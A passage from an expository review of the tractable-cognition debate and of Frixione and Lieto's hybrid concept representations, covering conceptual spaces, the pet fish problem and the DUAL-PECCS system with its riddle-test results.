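Szymanik and Verbrugge defend the assumption of unlimited inputs as an idealisation, like the point masses of Newtonian physics. They argue that any fixed maximum would be arbitrary, and that people can in principle form beliefs and plans for endlessly many situations. Linguists made progress by assuming that sentences could be of any length. These are good reasons to study how a model behaves as its inputs grow, but weaker reasons to reject a model that becomes slow only for inputs no person will ever meet. However, everyday inputs may be larger than they seem. A laboratory task might involve five cues, while a person interpreting a friend's remark can draw on years of acquaintance.

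The standard measure also reflects the worst cases, which may be rare. The travelling salesman problem is to decide whether a route can visit every city once and return home without exceeding a given length. It is NP-complete, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route just follows the circle. Szymanik and Verbrugge suggest that some models of the mind look intractable only because they include cases that people could not handle anyway.

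Van Rooij (2008) uses this idea to propose a more permissive limit in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the explosive growth depends only on some parameter, which can stay small while the input gets large. For consistency checking, the parameter can be the number of separate facts. Checking a formula of n symbols about k facts takes roughly n × 2ᵏ steps. With 1,000 symbols and 3 facts, that is 8,000 steps, or 0.008 seconds on the machine in the table. With 50 facts, the same check would take about 36,000 years. Van Rooij would therefore allow some models that the P-Cognition Thesis excludes.

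This keeps most of Frixione's idea and makes it more useful, because a psychologist has to name the parameter and find out whether it stays small in real life. The theory of belief would still have a problem, since people have beliefs about far more than three facts. Anyone defending the theory would have to show that people check each new belief against only a few others.

Some experimental evidence also bears on the limit. People learn many categories by combining simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", but reasoning with unrestricted combinations is intractable in general. A strict follower of the P-Cognition Thesis might therefore expect the mind to use a restricted language, such as Horn clauses, a simple form of logical rule that computers can process quickly. Szymanik and Verbrugge report that in 2016 Piantadosi and colleagues compared several candidate languages with people's answers,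 and that intractable ones fitted better than Horn clauses. They add that the question remains open because the study did not consider other tractable languages. Experiments on such categories have also often used only three or four yes-or-no features, which give at most 16 combinations, too few for an intractable language to cause trouble.

### Mathematics beyond the limit

Pantsar criticises the thesis using descriptive complexity, the study of how powerful a logical language has to be to express a problem. First-order logic allows statements about all or some objects, and second-order logic also allows statements about all or some sets of objects. For example, one can express that three colours are enough for a map by saying that there are three sets of countries such that every country belongs to exactly one set and no neighbours share a set. In 1974 the logician Ronald Fagin proved that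 the problems in NP are exactly those expressible by a statement of this form, which begins "there are sets or relations such that".

Second-order logic can therefore express problems that are probably intractable, and an extended version can express some that are provably intractable. But mathematicians have good reasons to want second-order logic, since ordinary first-order theories cannot distinguish the size of the set of whole numbers from that of the larger set of real numbers. Pantsar argues that if the P-Cognition Thesis applied directly to logical languages, the logic mathematicians need would be too complex for a model of how they think.

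He regards this as a false problem. Mathematicians work with formulas short enough to read, and they use diagrams and rules of thumb where a computer scientist would look for the most efficient general algorithm. Pantsar concludes that complexity classes are useful guidelines for models of the mind but cannot set strict limits.

The part of this argument about logic weakens Frixione's position only slightly. A language can express very hard problems without anyone having to solve them, just as English can describe a chess position that nobody can work out. Pantsar himself says that much of what second-order logic expresses is harmless. His point about the size of inputs is more serious, because it applies to every use of the thesis. But one of his illustrations is wrong. He writes that printing the largest number for which computers have tested the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about sums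 of primes, would take a thousand trillion pages. That number, 4 × 10¹⁸, has 19 digits and fits on one line.

### What the limit implies for machines

Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea of tractable cognition to artificial intelligence, whose systems are also finite. If brains and computers face the same limit, that limit is no reason to think that machines must fall short of people. It would also undercut one possible argument for human superiority, that brains can solve problems which are intractable for computers.

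Researchers can use the limit to judge which models could explain human thought, but not whether a machine running such a model would have experiences. A competence theory leaves out the algorithm and the hardware, and experience might depend on either. A machine could also be conscious in a way that resembles no model of human thought.

In 2025, Campero, Shiller, Aru and Simon published a framework that helps to place Frixione's argument. It sorts objections to consciousness in digital machines by level and by force. The levels correspond to the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses and its physical implementation. The mildest objections are that the right computation isn't enough for consciousness, without ruling out conscious digital machines. Stronger objections are that such machines are improbable in practice, and the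 strongest are that they are impossible.

Frixione's limit applies at the level of the function, and by itself it is no objection to digital consciousness. Someone could turn it into one by arguing that consciousness requires an intractable computation, but they would then have to explain how the brain performs that computation.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects at the level of implementation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. If he is right, a computer could compute every function that a human brain does, just as quickly, and still not be conscious. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course, though this would be more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

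Frixione could accept Seth's view and keep his argument about tractability. *Tractable Competence* works within the computational approach to cognition, but a person can believe that thinking is computation and still doubt that computation is enough for experience.

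## How should a machine represent concepts?

Frixione and Antonio Lieto think that a machine should store more than one representation of each concept, because people use concepts in two ways that are hard to reconcile. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. For instance, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. People also combine concepts, so anyone who knows "striped" and "umbrella" understands "striped umbrella" without having seen one. The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that the parts of a complex concept and how they are combined determine its meaning.

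In AI, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in some domain and the relations between them. Frixione and Lieto (2012), in *Representing Concepts in Formal Ontologies*, explain why most ontologies handle compositionality well and typicality badly. Some systems of the 1970s could record what was usually true of a category, but nobody had defined them precisely enough to prove much about their behaviour. Researchers later turned to description logics, which are precise and compositional but allow no exceptions, so anything such an ontology states about dogs has to hold for every dog. Since some dogs have lost a leg or a tail, Frixione and Lieto's example states only that a dog has some number of limbs and at most one tail, which is barely enough to tell someone what a dog is.

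Knowing a definition often does little to help people recognise the thing it defines. Most people know that water is H₂O, but they recognise it as a clear liquid with no smell. A kitchen robot would have to recognise water in the same way.

### The pet fish problem

A simple way to add typicality would be to give each concept a prototype, a description of its best example. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that concepts cannot be prototypes, because concepts have to be compositional and the prototype of a combination cannot always be built from the prototypes of its parts. His example was the concept "pet fish". A typical pet is warm and furry and a typical fish is greyish, but a guppy, which is a typical pet fish, is none of these.

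Fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, does not solve the problem either. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) retells an argument by the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith about Pina, a zebra with polka dots. Pina is an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra, say 0.97 out of 1, but a poor example of a zebra, say 0.2. In the simplest version of fuzzy logic, the score for "A and B" is the lower of the two separate scores, so Pina's score as a polka-dot zebra cannot exceed 0.2. Other versions calculate the score differently, but "A and B" can never score higher than A or B alone.

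### A fast system and a slow one

Frixione and Lieto agree with Fodor that prototypes and compositional symbols serve different functions, but disagree that only the symbols are concepts. They want a machine to have both, in separate components.

Frixione and Lieto also want a machine's concepts to include two kinds of typical information. The prototype view treats a person's concept of a cat as a summary of what cats are usually like, while the exemplar view treats it as a collection of remembered cats. *Towards an Extended Model of Conceptual Representations in Formal Ontologies* (Frixione and Lieto, 2014) reviews evidence for each. A penguin is far from the prototype of a bird, but someone who remembers one penguin can classify the next one quickly. When the psychologist Barbara Malt studied people's choices and reaction times in 1989, some participants relied on exemplars, a few on prototypes,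 and others on both. The best format may also depend on the category. A fruit-picking robot needs one prototype of an apple, not memories of thousands of nearly identical apples, but items of furniture differ so much that remembered examples may work better.

The division into components follows dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking (such as recognising Fido as a dog) from slow, deliberate thinking that follows explicit rules (such as working out where dogs belong in a taxonomy). In Frixione and Lieto's design, the fast system compares things with prototypes and exemplars, and the slow one reasons with a description logic. Typical features are kept outside the logic, so exceptions to them cannot make it inconsistent.

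Frixione and Lieto have proposed two ways to connect the systems. In the 2012 version, the machine tries deduction first and treats any result as final. Deduction usually yields nothing, because few everyday concepts have usable definitions, so the machine goes on to prototypes and then exemplars. Conclusions from these may add to the deductions but never contradict them. In a 2013 version, the fast system answers first and the slow one checks the answer. Frixione and Lieto consider the first version safer and the second closer to human thinking.

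In both versions, the definitions override the fast system's answer when the two conflict. This helps when the fast system classifies a whale as a fish, but it also means that a mistake in the ontology can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari later conceded that the advantages of the dual-process approach were still not completely clear.

### Combining concepts by overlap

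For the fast system, Frixione and Lieto use conceptual spaces, as in the Palermo robot. One space can hold both kinds of typical information, with each exemplar as a point and the prototype as the centre of the concept's region. Points closer to that centre are more typical. Lieto, Chella and Frixione combine two concepts by taking the overlap of their regions.

An invented two-axis space shows how this works for the pet fish. The first axis measures how much of its life an animal spends in water, from 0 to 10, and the second measures how closely it lives with people. A guppy is at (9, 7).

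| Concept | Time in water | Closeness to people | Centre of region | Guppy's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 8 to 10 | 0 to 8 | (9, 4) | 3.00 |
| Pet | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | (5, 8) | 4.12 |
| Pet fish (overlap) | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | (9, 7) | 0 |

The guppy is a perfect example of a pet fish, although it is some way from the centre of both the "pet" and "fish" regions. A conceptual space can represent this, unlike fuzzy logic, because the overlap between the two regions has its own centre.

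The method is compositional for regions but not for prototypes. If the pet region ran only from 7 to 9 on the second axis, its centre would still be (5, 8), but the centre of the overlap would move to (9, 7.5). The prototypes of "pet" and "fish" therefore do not determine the prototype of "pet fish". Fodor was right about prototypes, but the method avoids his objection by combining regions instead.

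The example also shows that the centre of a region can be a poor prototype. The centre of the pet region is an animal that spends half its life in water, which is more like a terrapin than a cat or a dog. The system could instead use the average of the pets it has encountered, most of which would be cats and dogs. But to find the prototype of a combined concept this way, it would need examples, and it may have none for a combination such as "polka-dot zebra".

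Overlap fails when one concept changes what the other means. Frixione and Lieto mention that a red face is not exactly red, and that "warm" means different things in "warm Swedish vacation" and "warm California vacation". If warm weather in general runs from 25 to 35 degrees Celsius and Swedish holiday weather from 12 to 24, the ranges do not overlap, so there could be no warm holidays in Sweden. Benjamin Adams and Martin Raubal proposed projecting "warm" onto the range of the other concept instead. If "warm" means the top third of the range, it covers 20 to 24 degrees in Sweden. In California, with a range of 18 to 36, it covers 30 to 36. Projection suits relative words such as "warm", but someone still has to decide which combinations need projection and which need overlap. Neither method works for "toy gun", because a toy gun is not a gun.

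Lieto and the computer scientist Gian Luca Pozzato later returned to logic, developing a description logic of typicality in which each typical property has a probability. When "pet" and "fish" suggest conflicting properties, those of the main noun, "fish", take priority. The logic doesn't need axes, but people have to supply the probabilities. Reasoning in it can also take exponential time in the worst case, so as a theory of the mind it would fail Frixione's test of tractability.

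### A common format for networks, symbols and diagrams

In a 2017 paper, Lieto, Chella and Frixione go further and argue that conceptual spaces could be a lingua franca for cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind as a whole. Such a model may need neural networks for perception, symbols for reasoning and diagrams for spatial problems, and designers often connect these ad hoc. If each format had an interpretation in a conceptual space, the model could use that space to pass information between them.

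Conceptual spaces add typicality and a link to perception to symbolic representations, and they offer a way to interpret what neural networks do. One can treat each layer of a network as a space with one axis per unit, and the connections between two layers as a transformation from one space to the next. The axes of the middle layers are usually hard to interpret, but they are easier to interpret in some networks, such as radial basis function networks. Each unit in such a network responds most strongly to one particular input and more weakly to inputs further away, so one can treat the unit as a prototype and its response as a measure of similarity.

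The case for diagrams starts with the example of three people at a small round table. B sits to the right of A, and C to the right of B, but C may be opposite A. A rule that anyone to the right of B is also to the right of A would give the wrong answer, and covering every seating plan would take a great many more rules. A system that stores the positions can simply inspect them. Stored positions also help the system track an object over time. If a ball rolls behind a screen at 10 centimetres per second, the system can expect it 30 centimetres further on after three seconds, and can treat a ball that appears there as the same one.

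The argument is strongest for diagrams, which are already geometric. It is weaker for neural networks, because it relies on radial basis function networks, which are unusually easy to interpret geometrically. Frixione and his co-authors suggest that conceptual spaces could guide the design of more transparent deep networks, but they do not build one.

### From a riddle to an answer

Lieto developed the idea of several representations further without Frixione. *A Computational Framework for Concept Representation in Cognitive Systems and Architectures* (Lieto 2014) starts from the philosopher Jesse Prinz's notion of a proxytype, an item from long-term memory that stands in for a category while a person is thinking about it. Prinz had mainly prototypes in mind. Lieto proposes heterogeneous proxytypes, where long-term memory holds several kinds of representation for one concept and the context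 determines which one is used. Seeing a penguin, for instance, would bring to mind a remembered penguin rather than the prototype of a bird.

*Dual PECCS* (Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, 2016) describes a working system based on this idea. The system's fast component stores prototypes and exemplars in conceptual spaces, and its slow component is OpenCyc, an ontology of more than 230,000 concepts. WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and numbers each group, links the two components. "Tiger" has the same number in both, so the system can pass from one to the other. Automatic matching produced about 13,000 links between OpenCyc and WordNet.

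DUAL-PECCS extracts the features of a short description, such as "The very big fish that eats plankton", and first compares them with its exemplars. If an exemplar is similar enough, the system chooses it. Otherwise it also checks the prototypes and chooses the closest representation, preferring an exemplar if there is a tie. In the fish example, the fast component proposes a whale. The ontology rejects the whale because it is a mammal, but accepts the next candidate, a whale shark. If the ontology rejects a set number of candidates, the system uses the ontology's own answer.

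It was tested on 112 simple riddles written by neuropsychologists, linguists and philosophers. Half called for a prototype, as in "The big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes" (a tiger). The other half called for an exemplar, as in the same description with white fur (a white tiger). The expected answers came from two experiments, one with 30 volunteers and one with 10 people who first learned about particular exemplars.

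| How the system got the features | Right concept | Right representation, where the concept was right |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by hand | 100 of 112 (89.3%) | 79 of 100 (79.0%) |
| Extracted from the text by the system | 87 of 112 (77.7%) | 62 of 87 (71.3%) |

With features entered by hand, in all 21 errors in the last column people used a prototype and the system chose an exemplar. For "The animal that eats bananas", people thought of monkeys in general, while the system chose a particular species, the roloway monkey. Since the system had missed only 12 riddles, between 44 and 56 of the 100 it solved must have called for a prototype, so it made this mistake in 38% to 48% of them. The cause is the rule that puts exemplars first. People often prefer exemplars, as the authors point out, but apparently not when a description is very general.

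It is unclear how much each component contributed, because no reported run used only one of them. Frixione and Lieto write that an early implementation of the hybrid design did considerably better than an ontology alone, but they give no figures. Riddles like these are probably easy for a current large language model, so DUAL-PECCS is now more interesting as a model of how people choose between representations. Its developers have connected it to four cognitive architectures, which shows that the design is compatible with different models of the mind, but not that people think this way.

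In *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended*, Lieto (2019) adds a third kind of typical knowledge, small theories of what makes something belong to its category. Such theories let people judge that a dog made to look like a raccoon is still a dog. In the new procedure, a theory can override a prototype. For example, an almost white zebra may look most like a typical white horse, but it lives on the savannah, which does not fit what people believe about horses. Lieto had not yet tested the procedure. As printed, it also keeps the answer "horse" when the animal is far from the theory of horses, the reverse of what the example requires.

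Frixione helped lay the groundwork for DUAL-PECCS, but he did not co-write the 2016 paper or Lieto's papers on proxytypes. He and Lieto had sketched the dual-process framework in 2010, in *Some General Considerations*, and Lieto, Radicioni and Rho cite the pair's later papers for the division into two components.

Frixione and Lieto also suggested a use in medicine, where doctors often describe a disease by symptoms that not every patient has. They pursued this idea with Cristina Amoretti and Greta Adamo in *Ontologies, Mental Disorders and Prototypes*, which proposes adding conceptual spaces to ontologies of psychiatric disorders. Under the diagnostic manual DSM-5, major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients may share only one symptom. A prototype could describe the usual symptoms without requiring every patient to have all of them.

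### One concept or several?

If a machine stores a prototype of a dog, several remembered dogs and a definition, one could say it has three concepts of a dog instead of one. The entry on concepts in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) describes three positions on the same question about people. Daniel Weiskopf argues that each structure is a separate concept. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique defend the more common view that a concept is a hybrid of these structures. Edouard Machery concludes that there are no concepts, because no single kind of thing does everything psychologists expect a concept to do.

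Lieto replies that the representations belong to one concept because they all point to the same conceptual entity. In DUAL-PECCS, this entity is little more than a WordNet number. The number keeps the representations together because people compiled WordNet and linked the other resources to it. A robot that learned about dogs on its own would need another way to recognize that its memories of Fido and its definition of a dog are about the same kind of animal.

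The encyclopedia's solution is to reserve "concept" for the mental symbol and to call the information that comes with it "conceptions". On this usage, DUAL-PECCS has one concept of a dog and several conceptions. Frixione and Lieto could accept this, since they take no position on which part of their system is truly conceptual. Their design only requires that the different kinds of information be useful for different tasks.

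### Who chooses the dimensions?

In DUAL-PECCS, people chose the dimensions. The prototype of a lion includes three measurements for its size, three numbers for its colour, and figures for the humidity, temperature, altitude and vegetation of the savannah. These dimensions are easy to understand, but some of them distort similarity. The system codes types of movement from 1 to 8, in the order swim, dig, crawl, walk, run, roll, jump and fly, so running is as close to rolling as it is to walking, and swimming is much closer to digging than to flying. Types of movement have no obvious order or distance between them, but a geometric space requires both.

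Frixione and Lieto reduce the problem by giving different parts of an ontology their own local spaces. Colours can have axes for hue, saturation and brightness, which would make no sense for vehicles. They doubt that one space could cover everything, and ask what axes the general concept "thing" would have. Someone still has to choose the axes for each local space, though each choice is smaller.

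Language models learn the dimensions of their spaces from text. Lieto, Chella and Frixione discussed an earlier technique that does this, word embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They objected that embeddings represent the similarity of words and not the structure of concepts, and that the individual axes are essentially meaningless. But OECS reports that the spaces in large language models sometimes reflect structure in the world, including the visual relations between colours. Orange can lie between red and yellow even if no single axis stands for hue, so an arrangement of points can be meaningful when the axes are not. This weakens the objection, but such a space is still harder to inspect than a hand-built one. When DUAL-PECCS classifies a whale as a fish, its designers can look up which features matched, whereas with a language model they would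 first have to find out how it represents size and diet.
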